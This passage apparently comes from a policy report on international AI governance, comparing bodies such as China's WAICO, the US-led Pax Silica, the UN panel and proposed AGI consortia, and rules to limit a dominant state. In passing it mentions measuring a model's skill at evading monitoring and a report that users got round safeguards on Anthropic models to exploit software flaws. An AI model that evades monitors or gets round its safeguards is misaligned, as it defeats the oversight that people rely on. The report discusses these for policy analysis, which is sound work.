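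His point about seats is fair. Most of WAICO's members have never taken part in the testing network or the OECD's partnership. They also seem to want what China is offering. Governments and private groups sent the UN more than 1,500 submissions before its own AI meeting that July. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that most of the non-government groups put safety first, while governments prioritised building capacity. A Chinese-led organisation that trains officials and spreads access to AI is so far doing what its members ask, which counts as leadership under the dominance test.

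The offer is still modest. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Even if all of them went to the other 37 members, each would get an average of about 27 a year. China also plans co-operation centres in several regions and wider access to Mazu, its AI-based weather warning system. China will run these programmes itself whatever WAICO's council decides, so for now members would lose little by voting against the host.

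Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that institutions gradually shape what people accept as good practice by bringing governments together, training officials and setting technical standards. In Caster's view, China can spread its approach without WAICO replacing other forums, provided that WAICO's members come to treat that approach as normal and carry it into more influential forums. The approach rests on "cyber sovereignty", each state's right to control the internet and AI on its territory, which Caster sees as a way to avoid human rights law.

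Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, similarly forecasts that China will first build agreement inside WAICO and then bring its members to the UN with a common position. The 38 members have about a fifth of the General Assembly's votes, enough for a bloc but far from a majority. Basu also observed in May that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions, but within weeks many of them had. Their signatures are weak evidence of conviction, because signing costs nothing and commits a country to very little. Basu doubts that these countries will fully adopt the Chinese model, because many also value human rights safeguards and deal with Europe and the United States.

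Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, sees WAICO mainly as a framework for things China already does with individual countries. Chinese standards might then spread more through models and data centres than through documents, and council votes would not show that spread. Martí had a similar worry about economic dependence in 1891. Basu gives the example of a Chinese language model that censors discussion of the right to protest wherever people use it.

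An international AI body could also come to serve one government through the way it defines "safety". Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference, found that Chinese regulators mostly use the word to mean security and control of information, and pay much less attention to AI that escapes human control. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that "human control" in China in effect means control by Communist Party bodies. A WAICO safety standard could therefore be largely a standard for content. However, several people Graylin met in Shanghai said, unprompted, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the IAEA. Blablová argues that WAICO could do real good if it led to stricter testing of Chinese models, some of which are easier to misuse than Western ones.

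Access to Chinese models will also affect how much members depend on China. Most leading Chinese models have been open-weight, and a country that has downloaded one keeps it even if its membership ends. Chatham House and Graylin both cite press reports that Beijing has discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. However, the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to close theirs. If China restricted access but exempted WAICO members, they would have much more to lose by leaving.

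All of this is a forecast. WAICO has held no council vote that could show China prevailing over a majority, so the first question of the dominance test cannot yet be answered. WAICO's written rules are more equal than Washington's in 1890 or the AIIB's in 2016, but they cover voting, while the critics are mostly concerned with staff, training and technology.

### Pax Silica and the American AI stack

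The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure AI's supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain signed its declaration with the United States, according to *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think-tank. By August it had 25 signatories. Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. He announced the new members at a summit in Washington in June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

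Pax Silica depends more on the United States for its host, chair and staff than WAICO does on China. WAICO's members will elect a chair and can outvote China, whereas Pax Silica has no council where members could outvote the United States and no secretariat apart from the State Department. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that the State Department described the project as a way to build coalitions, shape markets and advance national interests.

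No member can be outvoted in a body that holds no votes, so the best evidence of dominance is what the members sign. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI at the June summit. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to growth over strict regulation of AI. That is the Trump administration's policy at home, and it has little to do with supply chains. A group that governments joined to secure chips and minerals therefore served as a platform for the leading state's view of how to regulate AI.

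It is much harder to tell whether any of the members disagreed. Many governments want growth and would have signed such a text without American prompting. The European Union deserves the closest attention because it has the most detailed AI law in the world. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives security of supply and new openings for European business as the reasons for joining the supply-chain declaration. If the EU now relaxed its AI rules, the timing alone would not prove American influence, because the Commission had already proposed delaying parts of the law in November 2025, before Pax Silica existed.

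A signatory can leave Pax Silica by ceasing to take part, but it might lose the goodwill of the US government, which decides who may buy the best American chips. No member has yet tried to leave, and no report describes a threat against one.

The United States also promotes its technology without any international body. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI: chips, data centres, models and applications, with help from US lenders and diplomats. "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said in New Delhi in February 2026, as quoted by Basu. Countries that buy these packages are customers, not members, so they have no vote on the programme. A country that builds its hospitals and ministries around one supplier's system can find it costly to switch,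 whether the supplier is American or Chinese.

Washington's plan for AI policy, also from July 2025, gives international bodies a small role. Basu notes that its aim for them is to "counter Chinese influence". In January 2026 the United States withdrew from 66 bodies, including two groups that work on internet freedom and cyber security. Blablová thinks that rapid changes in US rules on foreign access to American models have made China look like the steadier partner. A leading state can lose influence through neglect, which may explain some of WAICO's appeal.

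### The testing institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing institutes, is the closest thing to an international body for frontier AI safety, and the United States was the first to lead it. Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, announced the plan for the network in May 2024, and the US institute chaired its meeting in San Francisco that November. The network had ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Neither China nor any Latin American country was a member.

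The network's work began when its American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1, a model from the US company Meta. They wanted to learn whether different teams would get the same results from the same test. Small differences in method changed the scores, which matters for any rule based on them. Llama's weights were public, so the institutes needed no permission to run it. The strongest American models are closed, and institutes that test them before release do so under voluntary agreements with the developers. A government has no formal veto, but it could stop much of the network's most useful work by telling its companies to end these agreements.

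In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the name of its own institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as co-ordinator. The network's new name suits American preferences, and a suspicious reader could take it as a sign that the network follows Washington even though the US no longer co-ordinates it.

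But Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name in February 2025, and the members published no disagreement over the change. The transfer of the chair is evidence against control by one government, because the first leader gave up the post after about a year, without the long bargaining that Intelsat needed. But the post was worth little to an administration that disliked the network's original purpose, which fits the pattern at Intelsat and ICANN, where Washington gave up what it no longer valued.

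Kenya is the only country that belongs to both this network and WAICO, and it may be the first that can compare how the two bodies treat a small member.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations created two AI bodies in August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted their terms of reference without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and review the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss AI policy.

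The panel's rules limit any one country's influence over it. No more than two members may share a nationality, and the first panel has two Americans and two Chinese. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The Secretary-General recommends all 40 experts and the Assembly appoints them, so a government cannot simply send its own candidate.

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and two states abstaining. The US representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. This is the clearest recorded disagreement in any of the AI bodies, and the United States, the leading state in AI, lost it almost as heavily as it lost the vote over Arafat's visa. The UN's work on AI does not follow the United States, judged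 by the first question of the dominance test.

Washington would probably have stopped very little by persuading others to vote against the panel, because the panel's reports bind nobody and it has no right to see inside a company's models. If American developers declined to help, its experts would have to rely on published evidence. The 117 votes in favour were a solid majority of the Assembly, but more than 70 members did not take part, so this was not the whole world opposing one government.

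There is also little sign that China controls these bodies, though it has worked hard at the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity. China and Zambia, another founder of WAICO, lead a group of about eighty countries and UN bodies on the same subject, according to Basu. Earlier that year the Assembly had adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Both resolutions passed by consensus, so neither shows whether its sponsor could have overcome opposition.

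The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the signing in Shanghai. Guterres used it to promote a global fund for AI skills, data and affordable computing power. Graylin points out that this closely matches WAICO's plans, and suggests that the two could compete or join up. WAICO has no rules yet, but Magliveras asks how the UN could avoid drawing on WAICO's work if WAICO produced binding rules first, since the UN is not negotiating any.

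The second session of the Dialogue is due in New York in 2027. Delegates will need visas from the US government, which opposes the UN's role in AI and has kept people out of UN meetings before. It could therefore keep delegates out of this session, which it could not do when the first session met in Switzerland.

### The OECD's AI partnership

The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies, has the most established of these institutions. France and Canada started the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in 2020 to bring experts and governments together, and in 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's work on AI. The joint body began with 44 countries, which were the OECD's members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. SESEC describes WAICO as the joint body's counterpart for developing countries, but Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong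 to both.

The partnership's founding is a small example of other states going ahead without the leading one. In 2019 the United States was the only G-7 member to oppose it, because US officials feared that it would lead to heavy regulation. The others continued, and Washington joined in May 2020, partly to offer an alternative to Chinese influence. The partnership does research and has no power to regulate, which is roughly what the United States wanted, but there is no evidence that France and Canada had planned anything much stronger.

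The United States pays about a fifth of the OECD's main budget, the largest share of any member. Decisions need consensus, so any member can block them, however little it pays. The OECD also runs a system through which AI companies voluntarily report how they manage risks and choose what to disclose. Most of the leading companies are American, so the system depends less on the US government's votes than on American companies' willingness to report. A member unhappy with the partnership could leave it with little loss. Leaving the OECD itself would be harder, because it also does its members' work on tax and trade.

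### The summits

The international AI summits have no headquarters, staff or budget of their own. The host pays for the meeting, invites the guests and chooses the subject, so the subject has changed with the host. Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. South Korea and Britain added innovation and inclusion to the agenda in Seoul in May 2024. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and jobs. India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, concentrated on development.

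Hosts have clearly shaped the subject of the summit four times, but they have less power over the governments that attend. In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance told the other governments that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Although the United States is the strongest state in AI, its refusal did not stop about 60 others, including China and India, from signing.

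In New Delhi the United States did sign, along with China and more than 80 other governments and organisations, though at the same meeting the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The text contained little that anyone could object to. A host can get every signature by asking for very little, and that may explain the lack of dissent in New Delhi better than any American influence over the draft.

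Safety became less prominent between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, and the Trump administration welcomed that. Yet France had chosen its theme before Trump returned to office, and India had its own reasons for wanting a summit about development. Rotating the host helped both countries move the series away from Britain's original focus on safety. It would also allow Switzerland, which is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, to bring safety back.

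## Proposed organisations for frontier AI, and rules to limit a leading state

Researchers have designed international AI bodies that could inspect data centres or stop training runs, and in late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits for AI laboratories. No government has adopted any of these plans. They are mainly evidence of what their authors think the leading states would accept, and most of the authors expect the United States to ask for a great deal.

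### Designs for a stronger body

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would set safety standards, check that countries and companies meet them, and widen access to AI. Companies would keep their models. The agency would begin by checking whether companies had published what they promised, and might later monitor chips remotely and send auditors into data centres. A separate agreement would penalise countries that failed to meet the agency's standards by barring them from importing the most advanced chips.

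This penalty could end a small country's hopes of training large models, but imposing it on an American laboratory would require other governments to cut off the United States. Taiwan makes most of the best chips and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, but Taiwan and the Netherlands both rely on US help for their defence. The agency could therefore be strict with every state except the leading one, even if its charter treated all members alike.

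Belfield also proposes an organisation that would train frontier models itself. The US government, its allies and large companies would share the cost, the data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Belfield expects the US government to reject decisions by consensus, one vote per state or weighted votes, because it would fear deadlock or being outvoted. It would therefore make the decisions itself after consulting its partners. Belfield ranks this partnership above a private or purely American project on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

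The allies' main protection would be their freedom to withdraw. That threat would weaken once the project had a powerful model and no longer needed their money and chip-making equipment. Belfield cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a precedent. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb.

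Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) borrows from Intelsat and offers the allies more. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States would provide 52% of the capital and have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. The other eight would share 15%. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

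Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the US government tries to take over the project. Half the computing capacity would be in other founding states, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut the data centres down, though these would be useful only if the host state could not disconnect them first. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt each model's weights (its trained parameters) and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed.

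The draft treaty attached to the proposal is weaker than the proposal. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but omits the requirement that the founders agree. It also counts enforcement of the project's rules as a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement against itself. Forethought calls the note work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, so these may be oversights. Governments drafting a real treaty could introduce the same weaknesses, by accident or on purpose.

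The founders include no Latin American or African country, nor China, India or France, though all could join later with fewer rights. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. Brazil would receive less than 0.2%, while a seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to control by a single government. Under these terms, Brazil might join even if it would prefer that the project did not exist, as Gruber's theory predicts.

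Other designs are modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, whose members pay according to national income and have one vote each. Belfield reports that the European Commission was considering proposals for €100 billion of AI research inspired by CERN. A joint AI laboratory like this would hold its own models, and its largest contributor would have no more votes than its smallest. But Belfield thinks CERN is a poor comparison. Rival states can share an accelerator because its results have little military use, but they would have good reason to steal a frontier model. A laboratory without the United States would also struggle to keep up. Belfield estimates that the largest training run of 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and as much power as a city of a million people.

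Some researchers who want to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would instead begin with a treaty between the United States and China. The two governments would lead a coalition that capped the size of training runs, tracked advanced chips and checked how data centres used them. On a Lawfare podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discusses a related plan, "AI 2040", in which the two countries delay superintelligence together. Each would have good reason to look for the other's violations and would be better able to find them than any small member. They would also share an interest in keeping everyone else's limits tight, so the treaty could let them dominate jointly even if it stopped either from dominating alone.

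| Design | Where the computing is | Who pays | Who decides | Who holds the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | Wherever companies build it | Left open | Left open | Companies |
| US-led partnership | United States | US, allies and companies | US government, after consultation | The partnership |
| Intelsat for AGI | Half in the US, half in other founding states | Shareholders; the US pays 52% | Weighted votes, with higher thresholds for major decisions | The organisation, with the weights split among founders |
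| Laboratory like CERN | A shared site | Members, by national income | One vote each | The laboratory |
| US–China treaty | Monitored sites in each country | Left open | Mainly the two governments | Each country's developers, within limits |

### Limits agreed by laboratories

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. They did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory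 that broke the rules.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI once wanted an international body to check AI development. In May 2023, they and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever proposed an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, Quartz reported. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still calling for mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, according to Mink in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

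Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to work on shared measures but argued that text prediction is a poor basis for a limit. It reflects only the first stage of training and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems through rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives one of his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scores lower on a combined measure of ability (137 against 149), so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

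Kaplan also warned that laboratories could easily make their figures look worse without weakening their models. They might also shift effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make AI stray from what people intend. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's ability, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

The two companies are debating what to measure, and the OpenAI proposal gives no government a role in setting the limits. In practice, this would exclude some governments far more than others. The US government can regulate both companies whatever they agree, and laboratory staff have already asked it to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). China's government could keep Chinese laboratories out of any agreement. Brazil, Kenya and even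 the European Union could regulate what companies sell in their markets, but they could not easily change a limit on training in California.

The companies' other proposals have a similar gap. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally co-ordinated way to pause. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic adopted a pause of its own, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. A company needs nobody's consent for such a step, so it can act quickly but can also reverse the decision.

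The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed the Manchester Compact, a government-led AI agreement on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Britain would promote it while chairing the G20 in 2027. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico are members, so they would at least take part in the talks. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, which would give each considerable power over how strict the text could be.

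### Whether one state should lead

Speed is one reason to accept a single leader. If AGI is only a few years away, a treaty that takes a decade to negotiate will come too late. Forethought notes that Intelsat's founders signed their first agreement two years after the US Congress authorised the project, partly because Washington kept developing countries out of the early talks. But terms founders set quickly can last for decades, as the Pan American Union's seat has. A quick negotiation may need a small group but does not require one member to hold a majority.

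Supporters of a single leader also point to security, because each additional partner gives spies another target. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. A reader's comment on Forethought's Intelsat report suggests that a joint project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Belfield replies that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with close allies. An American project would not automatically be secure either, since according to Belfield no company in 2024 could reliably keep out even organised criminals. Strict vetting and fewer copies of a model would improve security regardless of how votes were divided.

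The argument from power is harder to answer, because Washington might refuse to join a body that ignored its lead in AI. Forethought would therefore give the United States a majority. It expects that, without a joint project, the United States would dominate with no checks from its allies. However, the United States does not fully control the supply chain, because American companies depend on Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese suppliers. Forethought advises the allies to agree among themselves before they approach Washington. They could then threaten to withhold equipment or to build a rival project. Belfield doubts that the threat of a rival project would be credible, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China.

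Opponents of a single leading state fear what one government could do with control of superintelligence, including setting up a dictatorship. Belfield adds that rival states would have more to fear from a national project, because one leader could secretly order a surprise attack, and that they might respond with sabotage or force. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Washington has already intervened in access to frontier models, restricting or delaying it twice within about five weeks in mid-2026. Other governments had no vote on either decision, though both may have been sensible.

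But an allied project might not make outsiders safer. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that other countries could restrain a purely national project by threatening war, or by withholding chip-making equipment until they got access to its models. These threats would be less likely to work against a consortium, which would have more military power, might control the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer potential enemies. Outsiders would then depend on the consortium's members to restrain its leader. Threats of war are a dangerous safeguard, but a consortium whose leader only consults its allies could be worse for Brazil than a purely American project.

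These arguments somewhat support a small founding group for a body that trains models. They are much weaker for a body that only tests models, because it would cost far less and could leave the models with their developers.

### Rules to limit the leading state

A neutral seat, such as Geneva or Nairobi, stops the leading state from using its visas, courts or police against the organisation. This works well for a secretariat but not for data centres, which a government can seize if they are on its territory. Dividing the computing among several countries helps only if no country has enough to run the models alone. If the United States had half, it might be able to run them without the rest, unless splitting the model weights prevented this. Belfield also expects scattered data centres to be less efficient and harder to guard and monitor.

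Rotating the chair stops one government from controlling the agenda for long. The order should be fixed in advance, because members who elect a chair may keep choosing the same government, as the members of the Pan American Union did after 1923. A leading state could still work through a friendly chair, or through permanent staff who know the organisation's work better than a chair who leaves after a year. Rotation also gives every member a turn, including those that chair badly. For example, President Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa, a full member of the G20, to the 2026 summit in the United States, though Britain can invite it back when it chairs the group in 2027.

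Capping each member's share of the budget limits the damage if the largest payer stops paying. In Norland's organisation, a 20% cap would cut Norland's dues from $45 million to $11.25 million. If Norland then stopped paying, the other members could replace its money by raising their dues by 25% instead of doubling them. But the cap would shrink the budget from $90 million to about $56 million unless the other members paid more. Norland could get round the cap with earmarked gifts, free computing or donations from its companies, so the cap should cover those too. The UN already caps each member's share of its regular budget at 22%. A testing agency could probably manage with a similar cap, but a project to train frontier models might never raise enough money under one.

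Recruiting staff from all the members makes a secretariat less likely to adopt one country's view of the risks. The leading state can weaken this rule by lending staff it still pays, or by controlling security clearances. Under Belfield's partnership, US agencies would run personnel security, so they could in effect decide which foreigners worked there. A vetting panel from several countries would be fairer but slower. The organisation would also have to train people, because few countries have many experts who can test a frontier model.

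A double majority requires a proposal to pass two separate counts, as in Forethought's rule for major decisions. Suppose the eight smaller founders split their 15% of the votes equally, with about 1.9% each, and later members hold the remaining 33%. A proposal to release a model needs at least 66.7% of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders.

| Who supports the release | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Result |
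|---|---|---|---|
| The US and all later members | 85% | 1 of 9 | Fails |
| Everyone except the US | 48% | 8 of 9 | Fails |
| The US and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 of 9 | Fails |
| The US, five other founders and later members with 6% | 67.4% | 6 of 9 | Passes |

The rule stops the United States from releasing a model against the wishes of most founders, but still lets it block what everyone else wants. How votes are counted also matters. Companies may buy some of the 23% of equity set aside for later investors, but they cannot vote. If they bought all of it and the organisation counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It would then meet the two-thirds threshold alone, and the only remaining limit would be the requirement for founders' agreement, which the draft treaty omits.

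A leading state could also get round a double majority by having a decision classed as ordinary, or by pressuring five founders that rely on it for defence. The rule can cause deadlock, which could be dangerous if members needed a double majority to withdraw a faulty model. The founders should therefore require fewer votes to stop a model than to release one.

Inspection teams of mixed nationality make it harder for a government to hide a fault in its own companies' models or invent one in a rival's, but inspectors can still secretly work for their governments. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. An inspected state can also try to keep out the inspectors it fears most. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed.

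Mixed teams also expose a company's secrets to more countries. Belfield describes a remote check that would reveal less, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

A fixed date for renegotiation keeps the founders' terms from becoming permanent. Forethought's draft sets the date at five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The leading state could dispute whether AGI had arrived, although the draft would let an expert committee decide. It could also prolong the talks while the old terms stayed in force. Intelsat's European members wanted to renegotiate later because they expected the US lead to shrink. A state that controlled the first AGI, however, might have a much larger lead five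 years afterwards and could use the talks to demand better terms. An earlier date would protect the other members better, but would give the leading state less reason to join. If the leading state's extra votes expired on that date, as Comsat's could have done, the limits on its power should continue until a new treaty replaced them.

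## Where frontier AI differs from the inter-American case

The Pan American Union and the OAS had one member far stronger than the rest, and the others took decades to change the rules. Two states lead in frontier AI, private companies own most of the technology, and the US government has rewritten its export rules several times in two years. Some of these differences make it harder for one government to dominate an international body, and others make it easier.

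| | Inter-American system | Frontier AI | Effect on the risk of dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading states | One | Two | Lower for states that can switch, uncertain for the rest |
| Main means of pressure | Trade, aid and armed force | Chips, data centres and access to models | Higher |
| Who owns what the body deals with | Mostly governments | Mostly companies | Slightly lower |
| Free substitutes | Few | Open-weight models | Lower, while they last |
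| Pace of change | Decades | Months | Higher on balance |
| Who suffers if the body fails | Mainly the weaker members | The leading states too | Lower for safety, little change for access |

### A choice between two sponsors

China has now founded a rival organisation for AI, but no state in the hemisphere other than the United States could have founded a rival inter-American one with anything like US resources. Latin American governments still always had some alternative to Washington. Argentina, for example, could turn down the customs union in 1889 because Europe bought most of its exports.

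A second sponsor helps a small state only if the state can switch to it. Suppose that belonging to a US-led AI body is worth 10 to a small country, belonging to a Chinese-led one is worth 8, and belonging to neither is worth 4. If the US-led body were the only one, Washington could make demands that reduced the value of membership by almost 6 before the country left. With the Chinese-led body available, the country would leave after a loss of about 2. But Washington might refuse advanced chips to members of the Chinese-led body. If that cut the value of joining it from 8 to 5, the country would accept a loss of almost 5 to stay in the US-led body, nearly as much as if the Chinese-led one did not exist. Beijing could punish members of the US-led body in the same way, for example by withholding minerals.

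During the Cold War, the US government became stricter with Latin American states because they could turn to a rival sponsor. After Cuba exchanged dependence on the United States for dependence on the Soviet Union, Washington worked to exclude it from the OAS and sent troops to the Dominican Republic to keep that country from following Cuba.

Brazil is now trying to deal with both sides. A minister, Esther Dweck, attended the signing of WAICO's treaty in July (Brasil de Fato, *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026). Silva (2026), in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, calls Brazil's membership a hedge. According to Xinhua's *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026), the Brazilian government has argued in several forums that Brazil should not depend on a single technological model, Chinese or Western. Xinhua is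 a Chinese state agency and has an interest in praising the decision. But it also quotes a Brazilian sociologist, Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, who wants a closer alliance with China and still thinks Brazil needs its own strategy and data centres.

By August no Latin American state had joined both the Chinese-led WAICO and the US-led Pax Silica. This looks like the beginning of two blocs, although neither group yet requires much of its members. Washington and Beijing both have reasons to court Brazil, which has a large market and a strong university system, but Dominica has much less to bargain with. Competition between the two powers lowers the risk that one state will dominate AI governance everywhere, but many small states could still end up in a body that one of the two dominates.

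### Chips as leverage

Brazil had fewer options after 16 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass the chips on to other countries. Companies have 90 days to get licences for sales already in progress.

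The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of sending chips made by the US company Nvidia to China (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The case for including Brazil is less clear. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) points out that the rule names no Brazilian company and gives no evidence that chips were diverted there. *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data centre.

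Fear of diversion explains the rule better than a wish to punish countries for joining WAICO. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which all signed WAICO's treaty, but it also includes Singapore, one of the first countries to join Pax Silica, and omits South Africa, a founding signatory of WAICO. Whatever the motive, Washington can now approve or refuse Brazil's purchases, and it could use that power in later disputes.

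Queiroz explains how the rule favours American companies. A Brazilian firm needs a licence to buy chips for a data centre in Brazil, but a US-owned competitor building next door does not if it files monthly reports. The Brazilian government may also need US permission to equip a planned national supercomputer, a project of about R$1 billion meant to reduce the country's dependence on foreign computing. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reports that President Lula's government was, the next day, assessing the rule's effects.

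The rule also covers whom a data centre may serve. An operator anywhere in the world that uses chips under US export controls needs US permission to rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure of chip power. That is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip when it came out in 2022. A Brazilian-owned data centre in Brazil could therefore need US approval to serve its largest Chinese customers.

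The US government has used the same power more flexibly with China. Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026) describes a January 2026 policy that lets approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chips, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. More advanced chips remain off limits. In May the Commerce Department reminded sellers that they need licences to supply Chinese-owned companies in any country, according to Quartz (2026). To win support in an AI body, the US government could relax its controls for some members and tighten them for others.

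China has no equivalent power over chips. People in the industry told Graylin that the accelerators made by Huawei, China's leading chip designer, were about two generations behind the best international ones. Brazil can choose between good American and Chinese models, but Chinese chips are a much weaker alternative.

### Access to models

In June 2026 the US government extended its export controls to the use of AI models. On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials had reportedly heard that researchers could get round the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws.

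HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed some trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it withdrew the licence requirement.

The order had little precedent and went through few checks. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control such use. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued, but the government lifted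 the controls within three weeks of imposing them.

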